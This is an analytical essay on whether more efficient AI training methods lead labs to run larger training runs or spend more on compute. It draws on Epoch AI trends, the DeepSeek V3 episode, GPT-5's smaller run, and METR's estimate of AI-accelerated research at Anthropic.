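Some innovations save no arithmetic but remove obstacles to very large runs, as the September 2026 experimenters noted. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett), catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. The experiments for nine of them used a negligible number of operations. Many of these nine were new ways of carrying out the same mathematics, so their developers could check the results without training a whole model, but they needed a lot of hardware to test at scale. ZeRO, for instance, divides the memory that training requires among many chips, and its developers tested it on hardware about as powerful as 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

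Other innovations keep training stable. Gundlach and colleagues found that some normalization methods and learning-rate schedules saved little compute, but they note that these methods make training more reliable. Reliability is worth more in a $100 million run than in a $100 run, because a failed run wastes everything spent on it.

Suppose a lab wants to do a run of 10^26 FLOP, but its software fails beyond 10^25. A method that removes this limit has a compute-equivalent gain of 1 in every run the lab could already do, but it makes the next run ten times larger. This is the most direct way for a better training method to increase physical compute, and it works even with a logarithmic value curve, as long as the technical limit was what held the lab back.

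FlashAttention saves training time without reducing the number of operations. It arranges calculations so that a chip spends less time moving data. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, it cut training from 484 minutes to 320. For a lab's budget, this is like paying a lower price per operation.

### How larger runs improve recipes

If some gains appear only in large runs, a lab with more compute should find them more easily. Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one at 10^20 FLOP and its gain grows with d = 0.2. At 10^18 FLOP it needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old method, so a small team would probably discard it. At 10^22 FLOP it needs only 40% as much. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that growing compute makes such methods hard to miss. For example,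 if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

The same may be true of reinforcement learning. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward its successes, and a small model may never succeed. Forethought thinks the gains from this kind of training probably grow with scale, but knows of no study that has measured how they grow.

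A lab doesn't always need a large run to find a method that works best in large runs. In the example above, tests at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP would show gains of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40. The method is less efficient than the alternative in all three tests, but a careful researcher would notice the trend and might predict that it will be more efficient in larger runs. Such extrapolation is risky, since many trends don't continue, but it takes far less compute than training a large model with every new idea.

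The history of the field supports both views. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett found that about half the innovations in his catalogue took less compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips have become cheaper. These figures cover only the experiments in each innovation's first publication, and leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of closed labs, all of which probably take more compute.

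In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that access to large-scale compute gives a lab a significant research advantage. Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, suggests that compute-dependent advances have produced perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains. That figure relies on the study's classification, which its own small experiments only partly support.

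Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counters that when recipes become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability without buying more chips. It also argues that if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs were informative, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which left enough for fewer such experiments. There is no sign that progress slowed. In reply to a similar objection, Josephson says that an experiment leading labs now call small may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Such an experiment is large enough to reveal many of the gains that grow with the size of the run, but most other researchers can't afford it.

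### How strong is the loop?

Two numbers describe the full circuit. Let a be the percentage by which a lab increases its compute when efficiency rises by 1%, and b the percentage by which efficiency rises when the lab has 1% more compute. An initial 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a% more compute, which leads to a further ab% improvement, then (ab)² percent, and so on. If ab is between −1 and 1, the total is

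1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − ab)

so the loop multiplies the original improvement, measured in percentages or logarithms, by 1/(1 − ab). Compute rises by a/(1 − ab) percent for each initial 1%. If ab reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until money, chips or something else runs out.

The value curve determines a. If value is proportional to x^k, a is k ÷ (1 − k), which is 1 for the square-root curve. The next table shows how much larger the lab's run becomes after an initial twofold efficiency gain, for two illustrative values of b.

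| How value depends on effective compute x | a | First response only | Full loop, b = 0.4 | Full loop, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in a power-law error, exponent 0.093 | −0.09 | 6% smaller | 6% smaller | 5% smaller |
| Logarithm of x | 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| Proportional to x^0.3 | 0.43 | 35% larger | 43% larger | 58% larger |
| Proportional to x^0.5 | 1 | 2 times as large | 3.2 times as large | 32 times as large |

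For the square-root curve and b = 0.4, the loop multiplies the logarithm of the original gain by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. Efficiency therefore rises by a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2, instead of 2, and with a = 1, compute rises by the same factor. If a is zero, the original gain leads to no extra compute, so it doesn't matter how much compute helps research.

The response also takes time, because a lab has to order chips, wait for data centers and run the experiments. Even a few circuits could take years. And b depends on the compute available for research, which is not the same as the size of the final run. A lab that enlarges its final run by taking chips away from experiments may slow its own progress.

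In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also multiply the responses around a loop. They focus on a loop that needs no additional compute, in which better recipes produce more capable models, which help find better recipes. They estimate that this loop would sustain an acceleration by itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this effect is increasing. A stronger loop would also raise b, since larger runs would then produce better automated researchers.

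They start from a standard model of innovation, which helps explain what b depends on. In that model, the amount of new efficiency found each year is proportional to R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is research effort, A is the efficiency already achieved, λ is the return on effort, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes. If compute is the only research input and grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to R^(λ/β), so b is λ ÷ β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 1.5, b is 0.4.

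There is no good direct estimate of b for AI labs. A crude estimate can be made by assuming that all progress in recipes comes from growth in compute. If efficiency rises 2.7-fold a year while training compute rises fivefold, b is log 2.7 / log 5, or about 0.62. With this value of b and the square-root value curve, a twofold efficiency gain would make the lab's run about six times as large.

That estimate is probably too high, because researchers' ideas account for some of the progress. It also counts part of the progress twice. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the measured 2.7-fold yearly gain comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, which the current scaling law already includes. If that advantage accounted for half of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, b would fall to 0.31, and the run would become about 2.7 times as large instead of six times.

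## Did AI companies spend more after training became more efficient?

Training methods have improved quickly since 2020, and the leading labs have spent far more on training over the same years. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six). Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because chips have become better value. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year. The figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, although they cover different periods.

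The pattern began before today's language models. Training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending rather than better hardware.

### What a flat budget would have bought

Frontier labs increased their spending as training became more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate Matthew Barnett used for pretraining in his Epoch AI essay, a lab could instead match its old model for much less money or keep its budget flat.

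| What the lab does | Yearly change in spending | Yearly change in physical compute | Yearly change in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains an equally capable model | 0.22× | 0.33× | 1× |
| Keeps its budget flat | 1× | 1.49× | 4.5× |
| Follows the observed trend | 3.5× | 5× | 15× |

At these rates, a lab could match a $100 million model for about $22 million after one year and about $56,000 after five. With a flat budget, the lab's effective compute would grow about 1,800-fold in five years, compared with about 760,000-fold on the observed trend.

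The threefold rate is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the last two rows. If recipes improved tenfold a year, effective compute would grow about 15-fold on a flat budget and 50-fold on the observed trend, and the second figure would still be about 3.4 times the first. The ratio depends only on how fast budgets grew, so it would be the same even if better recipes had nothing to do with that growth.

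Total compute spending at the two largest independent labs has risen at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include inference, and some of the recent increase is due to higher prices. The price of a chip-hour rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

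Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is based mostly on models trained before DeepSeek's R1 started a public debate about whether labs still needed so many chips. The largest training run Epoch AI has identified is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek released V3, the model underneath R1, in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that V3 performed about as well overall as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests. It did worse on factual questions in English and slightly worse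 than Claude on software engineering.

DeepSeek's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million H100 hours Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. The elevenfold difference probably exaggerates DeepSeek's lead over the best American labs, because Llama is a dense model and Meta's training was unusually wasteful, as Rohin Shah argued about estimates of catch-up progress.

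DeepSeek's savings came partly from its mixture-of-experts design, which reduced the number of operations. DeepSeek also reduced the chip time per operation by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are faster to process, and by keeping chips computing while data moved between them.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run used the same share of research compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, DeepSeek's total research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. The company also had many more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that it had about 50,000 from the same Nvidia generation, worth around $1 billion.

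Amodei also argues that V3 was no cheaper than the existing trend predicted. At the fourfold yearly efficiency gain he guessed, matching the leading American models from up to a year earlier should cost a third or a quarter as much. He judges V3 somewhat worse than those models, by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would be "on trend". V3 therefore beat the trend only if the comparable American models cost more than about $45 million, and Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. He had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but if he is right, the leading labs learned little from V3 about efficiency that they hadn't already built into their plans.

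### The sell-off and the forecasts

Nvidia's stock fell 17% on January 27, 2025, a month after V3's release and a week after R1's. The company lost $589 billion in market value, a stock market record, according to Fortune (2025). The sell-off spread to companies that had expected to supply data centers with electricity. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reports that Constellation Energy fell 20% and Vistra more than a quarter.

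Some analysts expected companies to buy fewer chips. Raymond James thought DeepSeek's methods could reduce the need for large clusters, and Jefferies saw a possible cut in AI investment in 2026 if companies concentrated on efficiency, according to Kaohoon International's *DeepSeek Sparks Selloff, Analysts Split on AI's Future*. Analysts at William Blair expected little change at first because chips, data centers and power were all scarce. In the longer term, they wrote in a note quoted by Quartz, efficiency "could result in lower capex than previously envisioned". (Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers.)

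Others predicted the opposite. The investment bank Cantor expected the industry to want "more compute, not less", according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The economist Nouriel Roubini told Axios, in *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*, that DeepSeek would "massively increase demand for AI compute". Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, explains the logic behind such forecasts: reasoning models had been too expensive for many business uses, and a cheap one would make more of those uses profitable.

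The two camps were partly talking about different things, since the worries about large clusters were about training and Kahn's argument is about inference. Amodei was unusual in predicting that spending on training specifically would rise. He told ChinaTalk that the urge to build better models had so far "outstripped the trend of making things cheaper".

### What large buyers did next

Several of the biggest investment plans were already public when Nvidia's shares fell, so they can't have been a response to the panic. Microsoft was planning to invest $80 billion in AI that year, and Meta had announced at least $60 billion on the Friday before, according to NZ Herald. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a group of companies had announced a $500 billion data center project the previous week. Meta and the group could have taken V3 into account, since it had been out for about a month, but companies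 usually plan projects of that size over a much longer period.

By mid-February 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had together projected more than $320 billion of capital spending for the year, according to State Street Global Advisors' *Weekly Market Update* (2025). This total doesn't prove that cheaper AI increased investment, though it is sometimes cited as proof. At least $140 billion of it matches Microsoft's and Meta's earlier plans. The other $180 billion or so shows that Amazon and Alphabet didn't cut back after the sell-off, but to show that DeepSeek caused an increase, we would need to know what spending those two companies were planning, as of December, to announce.

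When asked about the issue soon afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason for spending. According to Constellation Research, he still thought heavy investment would be "a strategic advantage over time" and said Meta might learn otherwise, but it was "way too early to call that".

The cut that Jefferies had considered possible in 2026 did not happen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It projects $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected orders to collapse early were wrong.

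Investment didn't clearly speed up either. The hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, and in May 2026 they were forecasting similar growth for that year. Their spending in the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of Epoch AI's February projection. OpenAI's computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures in H100 equivalents, rose from about 100,000 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, growing about fourfold both in the year before the DeepSeek episode and in the year after. If efficiency strongly affects spending in either direction, a surprising gain should change these trends. The lack of a change is consistent with a weak effect, but also with Amodei's view that the labs weren't surprised.

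Slow construction makes any change in spending harder to see. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, which means that much of the spending in 2025 followed from earlier decisions. Most of the money also doesn't go to frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including inference. Much of the rest runs other companies' models and the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts.

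### What two rising trends leave open

In an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, published soon after the sell-off, Barnett uses the longer record to argue that if better algorithms reduced spending on compute, gains this large should have produced a visible decline instead of a more than thousandfold rise. He says the two trends "directly contradict" the idea that efficiency should decrease spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly calls the industry's combination of falling costs and rising total spending a classic case of the Jevons paradox.

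Barnett's evidence rules out the view that efficiency gains always reduce total spending, but spending might still have risen even faster without them. In the same way, efficient cars can save petrol in a country that burns more of it overall because the number of drivers has doubled.

We can learn little from the trend in training costs about how efficiency affects spending. Let a again be the percentage by which a lab's compute rises when its recipe becomes 1% more efficient. At a given chip price, spending changes by the same percentage, so a threefold efficiency gain multiplies spending by 3^a. Other factors, including cheaper chips, must account for the rest of the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs.

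| How value depends on effective compute x | Effect of a threefold recipe gain on spending | Yearly growth that other causes must explain |
|---|---|---|
| A constant minus b/x | 0.58× | 6.1× |
| Linear in a power-law error, exponent 0.093 | 0.91× | 3.8× |
| Logarithm of x | 1× | 3.5× |
| Proportional to x^0.3 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Proportional to x^0.5 | 3× | 1.2× |

Every row produces the same observed trend. In the first, better recipes cut spending by 42% a year, but an investment boom hides the cut. The last row is hard to reconcile with the record. Cheaper chips should affect spending in the same way as better recipes, so with a square-root value curve the two together would have raised spending about 4.5-fold a year. Actual growth was slower, so something else, such as a shortage of money or chips, must have held the labs back.

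Spending could also have risen for many other reasons, such as growing revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, according to You and Bye, about as fast as its compute spending was growing. But more efficient training can itself raise revenue, which then funds more spending, so a study that held revenue constant would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure. Revenue is a separate cause only to the extent that it grew for other reasons, such as businesses gradually adopting existing models.

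Investors' willingness to lend is easier to separate from revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the buildout, much of it arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. Lenders were evidently counting on future growth. They may have expected it partly because training recipes were improving and partly because of general enthusiasm for AI. We can't tell from the size of the loans how much each contributed.

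Competition could raise every lab's budget even if training methods didn't improve. Zuckerberg's reason for investing, to gain a strategic advantage, would apply just as well if training methods had not changed since 2020. Labs might even have spent more in that case, because buying chips would have been the main way to get ahead.

A shortage of compute can also lead labs to develop more efficient recipes. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Kahn quotes, called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to American export restrictions. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Amodei, however, thinks the restrictions weren't the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. If Zhang is right, the labs with the least compute will sometimes have the most efficient recipes. Comparing labs would then make efficiency appear to lead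 to smaller training runs, even if each lab would train a larger model if it had a better recipe.

### How to separate the causes

Chip purchases grew fastest before performance per dollar improved, which is rough evidence that cheaper compute was not the main reason for higher spending. According to *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests that seeing what AI could do mattered more to buyers than lower prices. However, these figures cover chips for all purposes, and growth often slows as a market gets larger.

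A better test would compare a lab's plans before and after it finds a more efficient method. Suppose a lab records the planned size of its next run, discovers a twofold gain, and revises the plan a month later. It should roughly double the planned compute if it has a square-root value curve and enough money, but leave the plan unchanged if the curve is logarithmic. Rivals usually don't learn of the method immediately, so they provide a comparison, because a change in investors' mood or chip prices would affect them too. To measure the slower effect through revenue, researchers would have to follow both groups for several years, and by then the rivals would probably have the same method.

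DeepSeek's publication of its methods created a similar opportunity for comparison. Labs that already used methods like these gained little, while other labs could now train more efficiently. If more efficient methods lead to larger training runs, the labs that gained more should have enlarged their planned runs by more after January 2025. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to know which methods each lab already used and how much compute it had planned to use before reading DeepSeek's report.

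In the simple model, cheaper chips have the same effect on spending as better recipes, so chip prices could provide another test if they changed for only some labs, for example through a new tax or a supplier's discount. Prices are also easier for outsiders to observe than secret recipes. But the largest suppliers often invest in the labs that buy from them. If a discount came with several billion dollars of new capital, it would be just as hard as before to tell which of the two had changed a lab's spending.

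## Do the savings go into larger training runs or into other uses of compute?

A lab uses the same chips for pretraining, post-training, experiments and inference. If a more efficient training method cuts the compute a pretraining run needs, the lab can make the run larger or move the spare chips to another use. The lab gets the most value from its chips when one more chip would add the same value in any of these uses.

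The cost of compute in the budget rule therefore depends on whether the lab can get more chips. A lab that can rent as many as it likes pays the market price for each one. For a lab with a fixed number of chips, the cost of using one for pretraining is the value it would have added elsewhere. Suppose the value of each use grows with the logarithm of its compute, and 1% more compute is worth $3 million in pretraining and $1 million in post-training. The lab should then give pretraining three quarters of the chips it divides between the two. Making pretraining twice as efficient doesn't change this split. But if a new method makes 1% more post-training compute worth $3 million as well, the best split becomes half and half, and pretraining loses a third of its chips even though it works as well as before.

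### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that four companies divide their compute between R&D and inference in very different proportions. R&D compute in this table covers both experiments and final training runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D spending per dollar of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | About the same | About $1 |
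| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 |

The Chinese companies' figures are the most reliable because they come from stock-market filings. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports and treated the whole cost of sales as inference. The OpenAI figure combines a projection with reports that Epoch AI interprets as showing a roughly even split. Z.ai's ratio probably reflects its small sales more than an unusual emphasis on research, since a company with few customers has little inference to pay for. OpenAI gave research a larger share of its compute in 2024 than in 2025.

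Denain and Wu's estimates imply that for each dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, it spent about $9 on other R&D compute. The equivalent figures are about $7 for Z.ai and $3.40 for MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the very uncertain cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run compute.

OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in 2024. A training method that halved this cost would have freed $250 million, enough to pay for about 18 days of the company's research compute at that year's rate. The company could easily have spent that money on experiments, and outsiders would have seen no change in total spending.

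### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, released that February. The exact amounts are uncertain.

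Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Researchers then developed the reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining budget would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would cost another $4 million. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new techniques also let a lab cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance, so a model could match the original for about $22 million.

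This explains why OpenAI shifted toward post-training but not why the whole run shrank. If every tripling stayed equally useful, the best way to spend the original $202 million would be to divide it evenly between pretraining and post-training. The result would be as good as multiplying the original pretraining budget by 25. A lab with that option should have kept the budget and changed the split.

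Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't yet make good use of so much post-training. It would have needed more high-quality training data, which takes time to design and collect, and many more experiments. Those experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model because reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt tasks repeatedly. OpenAI therefore probably took a smaller model and scaled post-training as far as its data, compute and schedule allowed.

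The company's R&D compute spending was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. A more efficient method thus coincided with a smaller flagship run and a larger research budget. GPT-5 counts against the loop if scale is measured by the final run, but in favor of it if scale is measured by training spending.

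### Chips, deadlines and a disappointing model

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives more weight to a shortage of chips. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier pattern. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 of all kinds at the start of 2025. He said using around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments.

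A rough calculation supports him. At 25% utilization, 10^27 FLOP takes about 1.1 billion chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 was equivalent to about 400,000 H100s, so the run would have occupied all of that capacity for nearly four months.

The shortage explains why OpenAI didn't train a model on 10^27 FLOP, but not why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained with the chips available earlier. Deadlines explain the smaller size better. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI argues that a new pretraining run of several months, or reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5, would have taken too long.

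The reception of GPT-4.5 may also have discouraged OpenAI from trying again at that scale. You believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as it should have. The essay uses eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released them within eight months, so their training recipes probably differed little. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its scores matched or exceeded what this relationship predicts.

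That is good evidence that pretraining still worked, but the model could still have been disappointing. The Llama relationship holds the training recipe fixed, whereas OpenAI had about two years after training GPT-4 to improve its recipe. A model that combined ten times the compute with a much better recipe should have clearly beaten the prediction. Even a model exactly on trend could be a poor investment if reasoning techniques delivered the same improvement for a fraction of the money.

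xAI provides a useful comparison because it had a data center large enough for a very big run. Its Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI has identified, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggests that xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. If so, having enough chips was not sufficient to make a huge run worthwhile, which supports Epoch AI's emphasis on returns.

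The two accounts of GPT-5 overlap too much to count as independent evidence. Transformer's writer copy-edited the Epoch AI article and used it as a key source. Transformer also got its chip estimates from You, who advised on the Epoch AI article.

### Was the fall temporary?

By one estimate Epoch AI cites, labs could increase the compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up within eight months. After that, each further tripling of post-training compute would require a large increase in the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that a shortage of good pretraining data or of tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this. Separately, You estimated that nobody would carry out a new pretraining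 run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but its training compute isn't public, and the evidence about its competitors is thin.

| Model | Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, early 2025 | About 10 times GPT-4's pretraining | Outside estimates | Fair |
| Grok 4, mid-2025 | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate | Fair |
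| GPT-5, August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate | Fair for the direction, but without a precise amount |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 10^27 FLOP | A commentator's guess from Anthropic's total compute | Low |
| GPT-6, 2026 | Not disclosed | None | None |

The guess for Mythos, an Anthropic model above the Opus line, is at least feasible, though that doesn't show Anthropic did a run that large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 0.84 million to 1.72 million. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 44% of that compute for three months, or 22% for six.

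Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos cost customers about five times as much, which might mean the model is about five times larger. Training a model that size would have taken five times the compute on the same amount of text, or 25 times if Anthropic increased the text in proportion. But the price could also be high because chips were scarce or customers were willing to pay more, so we can't determine the training compute from the price alone.

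At most, these clues suggest that at least one lab probably resumed larger runs in 2026. They don't confirm the prediction about GPT-6. If Mythos did use 10^27 FLOP, that would be twice Grok 4's total. Even then, You's forecast could still be right, because it covers only pretraining.

Even before GPT-5, the training compute of the best models was no longer keeping up with that of the largest runs. Epoch AI finds that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth, the rate seen in the largest runs, would have multiplied compute more than 50 times over that period. The largest runs often produced models that weren't the best available, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. In those years, a lab could evidently compete at the frontier without putting its efficiency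 gains into a much larger final run.

### Research agents and the demand for experiments

Labs now also use their chips to run AI agents that do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

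The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used as much as $23,000. If a thousand researchers used the median amount on 250 days a year, the total would be $600 million, more than OpenAI's final runs cost in 2024. OpenAI's actual cost would be lower, since list prices include a profit margin. The agents' work is technically inference, because they run on trained models, but it belongs in the research budget.

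Agents can also increase the demand for other compute, because somebody has to test the ideas they help produce. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labor by people and AI, and R is research compute. Suppose agents make a lab's researchers ten times as productive. One more unit of research compute then adds 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as much progress as before. If progress is worth as much as it used to be, the lab should keep adding research compute until that has grown tenfold too. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to take some of them from final runs or from customers. The exponents are assumptions, but the result that research compute should grow in step with labor doesn't depend on their exact values.

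Anthropic is the best-documented case of research speeding up. Staff from METR, the group that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement, a capability index, showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

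METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If METR is right, Anthropic's recipes began improving much faster without a matching change in the growth of its training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that recipes would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall capabilities to advance twice as fast. If better recipes quickly led a lab to train much larger models, its runs would also have grown faster than before. METR's conclusion allows for somewhat faster growth in Anthropic's runs, but not enough to explain the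 acceleration. A year is also a short time to look for a response, because new data centers come online slowly.

Tadepalli objects that METR's estimate overstates AI's contribution, because Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. In the model above, if labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the increase in progress on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would put AI's direct contribution at about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. Even with this incentive, how much Anthropic expanded its research compute would have depended on the chips it could get, and chips became more expensive in the first months of 2026.

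This is also a disagreement about where new chips went. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, while Tadepalli refers to all R&D compute, most of which goes to experiments at the companies with published estimates. Both could be right if Anthropic put most of its additional chips into experiments. Better information may become available, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. However, partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided compute between capabilities and safety.

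### Training a small model for longer

Inference uses chips that could otherwise go to training, but heavy use of a model can also justify a larger training run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and generating each token afterwards takes about 2 × N FLOP, so a smaller model needs less compute per token. It can match a larger one if the lab trains it on more text. This takes more training compute but may save far more during inference.

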